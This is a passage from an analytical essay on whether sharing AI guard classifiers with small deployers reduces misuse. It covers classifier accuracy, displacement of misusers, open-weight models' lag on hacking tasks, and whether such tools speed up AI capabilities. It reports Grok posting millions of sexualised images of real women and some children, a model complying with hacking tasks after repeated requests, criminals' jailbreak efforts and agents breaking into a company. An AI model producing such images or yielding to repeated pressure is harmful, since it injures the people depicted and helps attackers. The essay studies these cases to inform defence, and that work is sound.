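Some of this disagreement probably comes from how the researchers set up the classifiers, and deployers face the same problem. Young tested five classifiers with seven instruction formats. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by one percentage point, while ShieldGemma 2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Some classifiers did better with another company's format than with their own.

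Shahin and Alsmadi (2026), in *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, asked five versions of Llama Guard the same plain question, whether a prompt was safe. The versions caught between 7% and 76% of 100 attacks. This shows what can happen when a deployer doesn't follow the tool's instructions, although the test had no harmless prompts, so a classifier that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. A compressed version of Llama Guard 3 8B needed half the memory of the original but took more than twice as long per check, so a small firm that chose it to save money might end up with a slower tutor.

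Vague policies also cause trouble. If the tutoring firm bans "inappropriate help", a policy-reading classifier has no clear rule for whether a full solution to a homework problem counts. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard partly with internal policies that its staff had the experience and time to refine, so the published scores are closer to a best case than to what a new user should expect. *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), a study of people who build software on models that others have trained, found that developers were generally well aware of safety concerns but that their practices were often inadequate. They lacked concrete guidelines, and poor documentation made the concerns harder to address.

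Detecting harm is also easier than identifying its type. The tutor should respond very differently to a message about self-harm than to a request to cheat. Wu and colleagues tested whether classifiers put harmful prompts in the right category, and the best, gpt-oss-safeguard, had an F1 score of only 62. PolyGuard 8B, the best at detecting harmful prompts, scored 17. The models may have learned different lists of categories, which would explain part of the gap, but a firm that relies on the labels would face the same mismatch.

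A filter made for chat can fail badly when a deployer uses it on an agent. An agent may delete the wrong folder even when the text it exchanges with its tools is inoffensive. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) tested guard models on two sets of records of agents' actions. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 40% of the unsafe records in one set and 10% in the other, while a much larger general-purpose model caught 88% and 79%. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard also did poorly, with an average F1 score of 19 across three tests of this kind.

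A classifier's accuracy also depends on the language, and it isn't always highest in English. In *TRACE*, 17 of the 18 classifiers did better on Chinese prompts than on English ones. Accuracy is more likely to drop in languages with much less training data. OpenAI tested the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard on general-knowledge questions in 14 languages, and at its highest reasoning setting the model answered 82% correctly in Spanish but 53% in Yoruba. This is only indirect evidence, since answering exam questions is a different task from applying a policy. A firm with Yoruba-speaking pupils would need to test the classifier on those pupils' messages.

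Delay and cost rule out some tools but not all. In Shahin and Alsmadi's test, the smallest Llama Guard took about a sixth of a second per check and used less than a gigabyte of memory, so most firms could afford to run it. Classifiers that reason before deciding take longer. A comparison that Artificial Analysis made with Nvidia reports delay and the share of safe content allowed, as well as overall accuracy.

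Somebody also has to act on the results. If the tutor handles 5,000 messages a day and the classifier flags 2% of them, the firm gets 100 alerts, which take five hours to read at three minutes each. Because real misuse is rare, most will be false alarms, and after a few weeks the person responsible may well stop looking. Larger organisations have this problem too. According to Cybersecurity Insiders, 91% learn what an agent did only after it has acted. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, which describes the professional association's 2026 poll, concludes that controls are uneven and sometimes untested even though AI use at work has become normal.

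### Checking a filter without reading the messages

A deployer could find many of these problems by reading a sample of messages and counting the classifier's mistakes. But the tutoring firm may have promised its schools that nobody will read what pupils write. Large providers have the same difficulty with customers who don't allow their data to be kept or reviewed.

Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), three Microsoft researchers, propose a way round this in *CorrectGuard*. They ran a guard model on public examples with known correct labels and recorded which of its decisions were right. They then used these records to train a second model to predict whether the guard model's decision on a new message is right. The second model can run on private messages without anyone reading them.

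They tried this with three guard models on 13 public datasets, leaving out one dataset at a time to imitate the move to unfamiliar traffic. The datasets included many hidden instructions to agents as well as ordinary harmful requests, and the guard models did poorly on them. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard missed 49% of the harmful items on average and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones, and its decisions were right 69% of the time. The best second model, GPT-5.4 with a few examples in its instructions, was correct 83% of the time when judging whether a decision was right.

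The most practical use for the tutoring firm would be to sort decisions by how doubtful they are. Faulkner and colleagues used smaller second models that give a numerical score to pick out a group of a guard model's decisions in which at most 10% were wrong. This group made up between 24% and 36% of the decisions, depending on the guard. The firm could accept such decisions and send the rest to a stronger classifier. That is still a lot of extra checking, though pupils' ordinary questions would probably be easier to judge than the examples in the study's datasets.

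The method can't give the firm an error rate to report to a school. Even the best-calibrated scoring model's confidence differed from how often the decisions were right by about 20 percentage points on average. The researchers recommend the method for ranking decisions, not for estimating overall accuracy.

The method is less useful when privacy requirements are stricter. Some customers don't want even another model to read their messages, so the researchers also tried a version that uses scrambled numerical representations of the text. With a limit of 10% wrong decisions, this version could accept 14% of gpt-oss-safeguard's decisions and less than 2% of those of the other two guard models. The ordinary version uses GPT-5.4 as the second model, which runs on OpenAI's computers, so a school that keeps its data in-house would have to use a weaker model that it can run itself.

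### What could raise adoption

Defaults are probably the most promising way to get more deployers to use safeguards, because they affect even those who never think about safety. Ollama's defaults, for example, may affect how many hosts are exposed. When installed directly, Ollama accepts connections only from the same computer. Following the standard instructions for its Docker version, a ready-made package popular on servers, opens it to the network, and Ollama has no built-in password check. It is hard to tell from a scan which method each exposed host used, so nobody knows how much exposure the Docker default causes.

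Safeguards added later reach far fewer people than those included from the start. Xu and colleagues followed hosts whose version of Ollama had one of five known security flaws. By the end of the study, between 0.43% and 2.90% of them had upgraded at the same address. The true rate is somewhat higher, because the study didn't count owners who upgraded and also changed address. The most common version over the whole year dated from 2024 and had a flaw that could let attackers run their own code. If so few people install a free fix for a security flaw on their own computer, a developer can't expect many to add a guard model later, and would do better to include one with the model.

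Deployers will keep a default filter on only if they can tolerate its mistakes. PolyGuard 8B, which had the best F1 score on prompts in *TRACE*, wrongly flagged 9% of the safe ones. At that rate, an AI tutor would refuse about one harmless question in eleven, and whoever runs it would probably soon switch the filter off.

Cloud companies could also require safeguards from the customers who rent their machines. Xu and colleagues found that ten providers, led by Alibaba Cloud, accounted for 47% of the daily observations of exposed hosts. These companies could warn customers about an open connection or close it by default, and they could check from outside whether it was still open without reading anyone's data. Checking that a customer's classifier works would be much harder. They also have no control over computers in people's homes, and SentinelLABS places about a third of the hosts on telecom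 and residential networks.

Legal duties have so far fallen mainly on the companies that develop models, and there is little evidence on whether those duties lead other deployers to adopt these tools. A school's contract may have more effect on the tutoring firm. If the school asks for a filter, test results and a named person who reads the alerts, the firm has to provide them or lose the sale. But if the school asks only whether the firm has a filter, the firm can say yes even if it has never tested the one it installed.

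Insurance could work in a similar way. An insurer might charge less if a firm screens its tutor's answers and keeps records of what it blocked, as some insurers do for buildings with sprinklers. To set a fair price, the insurer would need to know how much a filter reduces claims. Current tests don't come close to measuring this, and for now the case for insurance rests on analogy.

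## Whether wider use of the tools reduces misuse

An insurer would count only the harm that people did with the firm's own tutor. For everyone else, a blocked request prevents harm only if the person who sent it doesn't get the same help from another model. If a bored pupil asks the maths tutor for a fake email from the school office, gets a refusal and gives up, the filter has prevented a phishing email. A professional fraudster who got the same refusal would probably get the email from another model about a minute later.

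Casual misusers try whatever tool is at hand, and most give up when it doesn't work. Determined misusers will use any tool that achieves their goal, so they look for another. Many people fall between the two, and the same person can be casual about sending spam but determined to humiliate a former partner.

### A simple model of displacement

The model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers. It estimates how much successful misuse falls when some deployers use safeguards:

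reduction = a × b × [1 − (1 − s) × m]

- a is the share of misuse attempts that meet a protected deployer.
- b is the share of those attempts that the deployer blocks.
- s is the share of blocked misusers who give up.
- m is the chance that a determined misuser succeeds elsewhere.

In an example with 1,000 attempts at misuse, protected deployers receive 60% of the attempts (a = 0.6) and block 80% of those (b = 0.8), or 480. Blocked people who try elsewhere succeed 90% of the time (m = 0.9). If 70% of blocked people give up (s = 0.7), the other 144 try elsewhere and about 130 succeed, so successful misuse falls by 350 attempts, or 35%. If only 10% give up (s = 0.1), 432 try elsewhere and about 389 succeed, so misuse falls by just 9%. The filter blocks the same number of requests in both cases but prevents nearly four times as much misuse when most misusers are casual.

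| | Mostly casual (s = 0.7) | Mostly determined (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 35% | 9% |
| More deployers have safeguards (a = 0.9) | 53% | 14% |
| The safeguards block more (b = 0.95) | 42% | 11% |
| Help is harder to find elsewhere (m = 0.5) | 41% | 26% |

The most effective measure against casual misusers is protecting more deployers. A much better classifier adds less than two percentage points against determined misusers, while making help harder to find elsewhere adds 17.

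Cottier's proposal would mainly raise *a*, probably only slightly, because the large providers already screen their own traffic and small deployers handle a modest share of the total. If spreading the tools raised *a* from 0.60 to 0.65, misuse would fall by 38% instead of 35% if most misusers are casual, and by 9.9% instead of 9.1% if most are determined.

The model overstates the benefit of wider use because determined misusers choose which deployer to try, so fewer of their attempts reach one with safeguards than the model assumes. It understates the benefit in other ways, by counting a safeguard that delays a fraudster by a month as a complete failure and by leaving out people who never try because they expect a refusal or a ban.

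It also counts every attempt equally, although some do far more harm than others. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 attempts come from casual misusers and do one unit of harm each, while 10 come from determined misusers and do 1,000 units each. If successful attempts fall by 35% among casual misusers and 9% among determined ones, the total number falls by 35%, but total harm falls by only 11%. A provider could truthfully report a large drop in misuse while most of the harm continued.

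### Where people go after a refusal

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, analysed 163 conversations from 21 cybercrime forums between January and July 2025. The most common theme was how to misuse ordinary, legal AI products. Of the 61 conversations that mentioned such products, 32 mentioned ChatGPT, 17 DeepSeek and 12 Claude. This suggests that safeguards have not simply driven criminals to unguarded models, because the forums would then presumably be full of advice about those models.

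Forum members liked open-weight models because they have fewer restrictions and nobody can monitor a copy on a private computer. But many thought them too weak for serious work. One said a "hobby AI" on a gaming computer would never have even 1% of the speed, power and depth of a commercial model. That helps explain why they put so much effort into jailbreaks, the subject of about one in eight passages the researchers coded. Others used stolen or fake accounts. One seller offered Google accounts with a $250-a-month AI subscription for $80 each.

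Criminals also sell AI tools to each other. Dupont and colleagues found 27 of them, including WormGPT and FraudGPT, but experienced members dismissed several as scams or as jailbroken versions of ordinary chatbots. Buyers also worried that a seller might steal whatever they typed in.

In early 2025, a criminal whom ChatGPT had refused could go elsewhere, but every alternative had drawbacks. For difficult technical work, m was probably well below 1. For scams it was probably close to 1, since a convincing message doesn't require the strongest model, and forum members were more hopeful about using AI for scams than for writing malware.

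Monitoring may deter some people from attempting misuse. Forum members widely believed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate with the police, and they advised each other to remove identifying details from their prompts. However, such worries made up only 3.2% of the coded passages.

The forum evidence has some gaps. People may discuss ChatGPT because it is famous but use something else. The most capable criminals have reason to keep their methods secret, and some forum members are undercover analysts. The researchers also left out conversations about making sexual images, which came mainly from forums with less skilled members, so the study has the least evidence about the casual misusers whom filters are most likely to stop. Open-weight models have also improved a great deal since July 2025.

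The few cases in Anthropic's threat reports are mixed evidence on displacement. The chikungunya platform automatically sent a competitor's model whatever Claude would refuse, while the people at Zhipu gave up on Fable. Both were organised groups with a lot to gain, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what the bored pupil would do.

### What a determined misuser loses by switching

Someone who switches from ChatGPT or Claude to a downloaded open-weight model gets a level of ability that closed models reached somewhat earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding the day a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, and the lag grows by a day every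 day until someone releases a better open model.

The gap is wider for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a comparison for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, scored where closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, that summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months before. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model from nearly seven months before.

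Epoch AI had also estimated the gap in general ability, averaging it over the first months of 2026.

| Measurement | Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best US open model | Amazon Ergo | About 6 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best models | 4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
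| AISI, mid-2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 |

Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions developers can't train on.

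It's also unclear whether the gap is growing. AISI found that it had narrowed from between six and ten months through most of 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, it could now widen to nine months because Chinese developers have less access to advanced chips and American companies have made it harder to train a model on their models' answers.

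A gap of a few months between closed and open-weight models makes no difference for most fraud, since last year's models could already write an excellent phishing email. It matters much more to someone trying to find unknown flaws in well-protected systems. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated as critical in cybersecurity, came out in September 2026. If the six-to-seven-month gap holds, an open-weight model will match it around March or April 2027. That is a rough guess, because AISI warns that the past gap doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps in closed models' hacking skills.

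Older abilities can still be dangerous, though. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users.

The safeguards on open models do little to hinder hackers. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks but complied after the testers asked a few more times. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 would help develop attacks on software and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

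Switching to an open model may even save an attacker money. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated a cost per task of $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, at the developers' list prices. For Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the figures were $12.50 and $0.28. The main drawbacks for the attacker are that the open model is somewhat less capable and takes time to set up. An attacker who finds one of the thousands of exposed Ollama hosts can skip the setup.

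### The sexualised images made with Grok

Casual misuse can do great harm if it is easy enough. In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that they could reply to a photo of a woman and tell Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), to "put her in a bikini". Grok then posted the altered picture publicly.

The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. By a conservative estimate, at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

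The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, used AI to help examine a random sample of 20,000 Grok images and classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The same share of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days is about 3 million. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that this equals 190 a minute and that an estimated 23,000 of the images showed children.

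The two totals differ partly because the nonprofit also counted men and children and covered a longer period. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* gives that period as December 29 to January 8, which is probably right because Engadget's end date of January 9 would make it 12 days. The sample is so large that chance could change the 65% by less than a point. The choice of where to draw the line between sexualised and ordinary images adds more uncertainty. The figure for children implies only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction.

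People could already make fake nudes without Grok, using websites and apps that had existed for years. But in a 24-hour count on January 5 and 6, users made about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nude images an hour with Grok, 84 times as many as on the five largest deepfake websites combined. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because a public count misses pictures that people make privately. Even so, it suggests that most people who misused Grok would never have looked for a specialised site, uploaded a photo and perhaps paid a fee. In the model, m was already high and s was probably high too, and a filter helps most when both are high.

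xAI's fixes left obvious gaps. On January 9, X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers, but anybody could still use the "Edit image" button or the separate Grok app and website. On January 14, xAI announced that Grok on X would no longer put real people into revealing clothes. Engadget reported that the separate app still did so. A user whom X had blocked could therefore get the same picture from the same company by opening another app.

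Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January and restored access within about three weeks. Reuters later found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the people in them hadn't consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. By October, SpaceXAI had stopped UK users from making, viewing or sharing pornography with the separate Grok service.

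The regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January. Nine months later, it had gathered its evidence and was still deciding whether X had broken the law, according to *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*. If Ofcom provisionally finds a breach, X can respond before the final decision. In September, Ofcom also warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

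The published estimates end before the fix of January 14, so they can't show how much misuse it prevented. An effective filter from the start would very likely have prevented most of these images. That supports filtering, but it gives little support to the claim that spreading tools reduces misuse. xAI was a large AI developer, and OpenAI's free moderation service had been able to screen images since 2024. xAI announced its restriction within weeks of the public outcry, so it probably hadn't been waiting for somebody to release a better classifier. It lacked a reason to use one until governments and angry users put pressure on it.

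### Hash matching, an older shared tool

Online platforms have shared a screening tool for child sexual abuse images for much longer. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009. It turns a picture into a hash, a string of numbers that stays nearly the same if somebody resizes the picture or changes its colours. Organisations such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children maintain lists of hashes of known abuse images, and a platform compares the hash of each upload with such a list.

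Microsoft offers PhotoDNA free to qualifying organisations, so a small platform can detect illegal images without collecting such images to build its own detector. Cottier proposed something quite similar for language models.

Many companies use hash matching, but a few large ones account for most of the detections. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 36.2 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2023, and Facebook and Instagram sent about 80% of them. Some of these reports came from classifiers and user complaints rather than hash matching. If guard models follow the same pattern, one large platform that installs a guard model will catch more misuse than a hundred small deployers.

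Reports fell to 20.5 million in 2024. More than half of the fall came from a change in counting that let companies combine reports about the same incident. Counting the incidents separately gives 29.2 million. The National Center attributed part of the remaining fall to end-to-end encryption, which prevents a platform from reading its users' messages. Meta had begun to make this the default on Messenger in December 2023. Some of the images were probably still on the same companies' platforms but could no longer be detected, so fewer detections doesn't necessarily mean less abuse.

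It is hard to measure how many offenders move elsewhere, but search engines provide some evidence. Chad Steel's *Web-based child pornography* (2015) found that searches for such material fell by 67% in a year after Google and Microsoft began to block them. The Russian search engine Yandex took no similar steps and had no comparable fall. This suggests that the blocking led many casual searchers to give up, although some may have moved to private networks that the search data didn't cover.

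Guard models will probably achieve less than hash matching. PhotoDNA, a hash-matching tool, only checks whether a picture is a copy of one on a list. It makes few mistakes, and almost everybody agrees that the listed pictures are illegal. A guard model has to classify new text under rules that differ between deployers. But hash matching can't recognise a newly generated image, because no organisation has added it to a list yet, so it couldn't have replaced a classifier on Grok.

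### Whether weak deployers undo the gains

Someone determined to misuse a language model needs only one that will help. If twenty deployers offer sufficiently capable models, and each would independently turn a particular hacker away 90% of the time, the hacker has an 88% chance of finding at least one that helps. To reduce that chance to 50%, each deployer would have to refuse nearly 97% of the time. If even one deployer has no safeguards, the hacker can get help there no matter how often the others refuse.

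This argument is a good reason not to expect much from voluntary tools against the most severe misuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI, who thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". It also reports that the White House's voluntary reviews don't yet seem to cover open models. But the argument is much weaker for casual misuse. The bored pupil won't try twenty chatbots, and a filter on Grok was still worth having even though undressing websites existed.

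Delaying determined misusers may be worthwhile even if they eventually get through. If bans stop a gang of fraudsters from working for two weeks in every three months, the gang loses about 15% of its working time, which is more than the 9% reduction in the model. Criminals in the forum conversations spent time working on jailbreaks, buying accounts from strangers and arguing about which tools were scams, and they could have spent that time on victims. Nobody has measured how much crime this lost time prevents. Providers could help by publishing how long banned groups take to return.

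AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. How much that time helps depends on who has to act. A browser developer with early access to a strong closed model might find and fix a flaw within days, but users who don't install the update stay exposed. Papadatos points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, emphasises that open models help defenders. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and he argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Both may be right, since Hugging Face has the engineers to adapt a model in a crisis and most hospitals don't.

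Other researchers would put more effort into society's own defences. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defences that don't all depend on limiting what models will do. They call resilience the most neglected of these and argue that it must become central. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already proposed a three-step cycle to help society keep adapting as advanced AI spreads.

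Two of the three had held a similar view for years. In a 2023 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that trying to control the supply of misinformation or spam is brittle compared with helping people defend themselves. They also noted that there seemed to be no documented malicious use of language models outside research. Anthropic's threat reports have since described such use. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about supply has held up better, since open models have stayed only months behind the best closed ones.

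For example, a school office could phone parents before changing any payment details. This would stop a fake invoice whether the fraudster wrote it with ChatGPT, a stolen account or a downloaded model, so switching between them would not help. If such habits stopped a fifth of the misuse that got past the deployers' safeguards, the modelled total reduction in misuse would rise from 9% to 27% if most misusers are determined, and from 35% to 48% if most are casual.

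Resilience also costs money, and much of the work falls on the people at risk. Governments have been reluctant to invest in it, a problem that the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* discusses alongside the drawbacks of restricting what companies release. It also works better against some harms than others. A phishing email does no damage until somebody believes it, so the recipient has time to check it with a phone call. But a sexualised picture of a real woman harms her as soon as Grok posts it, and no reasonable precaution on her part would prevent that. Faster removal limits how far the picture spreads, but only a safeguard on the model can stop Grok from making it.

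## Whether releasing the tools speeds up AI capabilities or adds other risks

A tool that prevents some misuse could still do more harm than good if releasing it helped people build more powerful models. The tool might contain engineering knowledge that developers lack, or a model or dataset that they can use for training. The safety training it supports might also make models more useful in general, and safeguards might attract customers whose payments fund the next model.

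Developers would make progress without any of these tools, so what matters is how much a release adds. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of that background progress:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

- i is the money a developer spends on computing power for training.
- f_h converts the money into a number of computing operations, and improves as chips get cheaper.
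- f_a converts the operations into performance, and improves as training methods get better.

Both conversions have improved quickly. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. For language models, Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given performance halves every 10 to 25 months, while the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Together, these trends would halve the cost of reaching a given performance every 7 to 12 months.

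At that pace, a tool that made training 1% cheaper would bring a given level of performance forward by three to five days. This is a rough guide, because the estimates date from 2023 and the model leaves out staff and data. If progress is faster now, the same saving would gain even less time.

### Engineering knowledge inside a tool

Cottier's strongest reason for caution about free software is what he calls a diffusion cascade. It starts when one company has a model that nobody else has the knowledge or money to build. Other people then publish things that help in building one, such as training code, a large dataset, a smaller model of the same design or a paper that gives the right settings. Each removes an obstacle, until another group can build a similar model even though the first company never released its own.

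Software was important to the spread of models like GPT-3. Nvidia's Megatron-LM, first published in 2019, helps developers split the training of one model across many chips. Meta used it for OPT-175B, and other developers used it for Jurassic-1-Jumbo and BLOOM, which are of similar size. Cottier ranked open-source software for large-scale training as the third-largest factor that sped up the development of GPT-3-like models, after publicity about GPT-3's abilities and donated computing power.

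Even this software saved only limited time. Cottier's best guess, reported by Rethink Priorities, is that a lack of open-source code delayed the volunteer group EleutherAI by two months and Meta by two weeks. Publishing all of a model's training settings saved an estimated 8% of the computing cost of replicating it, which by the calculation above is equivalent to 26 to 45 days of ordinary progress. Code does little to remove the main obstacle, which was the price of computing power.

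A classifier that recognises phishing emails doesn't help developers keep thousands of chips working together to train a large model, as Megatron-LM does. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, it published the model's weights, instructions for writing policies and a short technical report. The report only outlined the training method, which used rewards. Other developers already trained models that way, so they learned little about how to build a stronger one.

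Some other deployment tools are closer to training software. Developers often train agents by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success, which requires many isolated environments where a mistake does no damage. A sandbox built to contain agents in use, such as Nvidia's OpenShell, might also work for training them. Testing software can help developers find which version of a model works best. Experienced developers would probably save little work by using these tools, because they have already had to build such systems, but a new company could save some weeks.

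Cottier ranked publicity as the largest accelerator, and safeguards can generate some publicity too. DeepMind and Google already had the staff, data and chips to build something like GPT-3, but they lacked the insight that such a large model would be so useful. A free guard model is unlikely to give a competitor such an insight, but an announcement that a new model needs special protection because it can break into well-defended systems might, since it also reveals what the model can do.

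### Reusing the model or its data

Someone could download a guard model and build something else from it. Releasing gpt-oss-safeguard adds very little to what they could already do, because OpenAI made it by retraining its gpt-oss models, which it had already released under the same licence. Anyone who wants a general model to build on would do better to start with gpt-oss. The same reasoning applies to the original Llama Guard, which Meta built from Llama 2.

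Using the classifier to choose training data would be more useful. OpenAI says gpt-oss-safeguard can label content for purposes other than safety. A developer could give it the policy "keep only clear and correct explanations of mathematics", run the classifier over millions of web pages and train a new model on the pages it keeps. Better data would improve f_a, the conversion of computation into performance.

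How much the release speeds up AI capabilities depends on how much better gpt-oss-safeguard labels training data than the tools developers already have. OpenAI's tests suggest that it applies written safety policies better than gpt-oss and about as well as GPT-5 Thinking, so it may also be good at following a policy on data quality. OpenAI forbids customers to train competing models on its hosted models' outputs, but gpt-oss-safeguard's licence has no such ban. This difference is probably the best argument that the release helped developers at all, but without the release they could still have trained their own labeller or used another open-weight model.

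The datasets used to train guard models are small compared with those used to train general language models. At 500 words each, WildGuard's 92,000 labelled examples would total 46 million words, whereas GPT-3 was trained on hundreds of billions. Cottier's advice to keep new datasets private concerned large ones, such as the text collection that EleutherAI used to train its largest model, part of which Meta used for OPT-175B.

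Small datasets can still change how a model behaves. Someone could train a model to produce the answers labeled harmful in WildGuard's examples. That would increase the risk of misuse without making the model more capable. People can already remove a model's refusals with a little harmful training data from elsewhere.

### Where safety and general ability overlap

Some safety work also makes models more useful in general. For example, the 2022 joint statement recommended training models on human feedback, and people tend to prefer answers that are correct and well written as well as harmless. A deployment tool that made this training easier would also help developers make more capable products.

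Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether chat models with greater general ability also rank higher on safety tests. They gave each of 26 models an ability score based on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, then compared the models' ranking on ability with their ranking on various safety tests. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

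| What the safety test measures | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Recognising what is ethical | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer (two tests) | 0.79 and 0.62 |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Resisting one kind of automated jailbreak | −0.43 |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
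| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so several of the safety tests were about as closely tied to general ability as the ability tests were. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they examined largely track ability. They worry about "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a more capable model as a safer one.

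The results are fairly reassuring about deployment tools, which mostly deal with jailbreaks and dangerous requests. Models didn't get better at resisting jailbreaks simply by becoming more capable, so a tool that improves resistance probably does something different from ordinary capabilities research. The figure for biological weapons is less informative than it looks, because models lose points on that test for answering questions correctly, so a model that knows more biology almost automatically scores worse.

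A correlation across models also can't show what happens when a developer does more safety work on one model. To find out whether a safety method increases ability, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the method and compare the results.

Later studies found weaker or more complicated links between safety and general quality. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how prone models are to dangerous behaviour when acting as agents, reports a correlation of only about 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best models for general quality but among the worst for safety, while Claude 4 Sonnet did well on both.

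The tutoring firm might be more interested in *ELBench* (2026), a test of models for education. Six of its nine models had overall scores too close to tell apart, but their safety scores differed by up to 19.5 points. Safety correlated at −0.83 with results in basic education and −0.35 with general ability, so the models that were best at schoolwork tended to be less safe. With only nine models, however, the results are compatible with a correlation between safety and general ability anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.4.

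Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, give a good reason to be wary of such small samples. Among seven models, those that refused to carry out harmful tasks seemed worse at recognising harmless behaviour (a correlation of −0.64), but the correlation was 0.02 among 18 models. About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so a researcher could easily see a trade-off that doesn't exist.

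Wang and colleagues also found that how closely a safety test's results track general knowledge depends on how the test counts mistakes. In one part of the study, models judged whether records of agents' actions were unsafe. Their accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records they correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16 with those scores.

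Recognising harm depends partly on understanding what is going on, which more capable models do better. This is a reason to expect guard models to improve as general models do, but a much weaker reason to expect better guard models to improve general models.

### Safeguards that open new markets

The remaining way the tools could speed up capabilities is by increasing *i*, the money available for training. A bank that can't use a model safely won't pay for it. If a safeguard solves that problem, the provider gains a customer and can spend some of the income on training a more powerful model.

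Anthropic's customers have described something close to this when praising Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets them keep their own records. In Anthropic's announcement, one customer that does highly sensitive work says the safeguards let it use AI in areas where it couldn't before. Wells Fargo says that keeping custody of its data lets its teams use the most advanced models while meeting its legal obligations. The payment company Stripe expects the system to let it use the models covered by Anthropic's retention rule.

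These statements come from a company's announcement of its own product, so they are bound to be favourable. Help Net Security notes that the more than 100 customers who helped design the system were a self-selected group of large buyers. They included every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. None of the statements includes a figure for how much more the customer will spend.

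Anthropic had also created much of the obstacle itself with its 30-day retention rule. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards therefore partly restored a market that an earlier safeguard had closed. Together, the two safeguards may have left Anthropic with little more revenue than if it had never required retention.

If Anthropic hadn't solved the problem with its data retention rule, some of the demand would have gone elsewhere. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic had acknowledged the rule posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. Competitors didn't follow, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, and OpenAI offered an alternative before Anthropic did.

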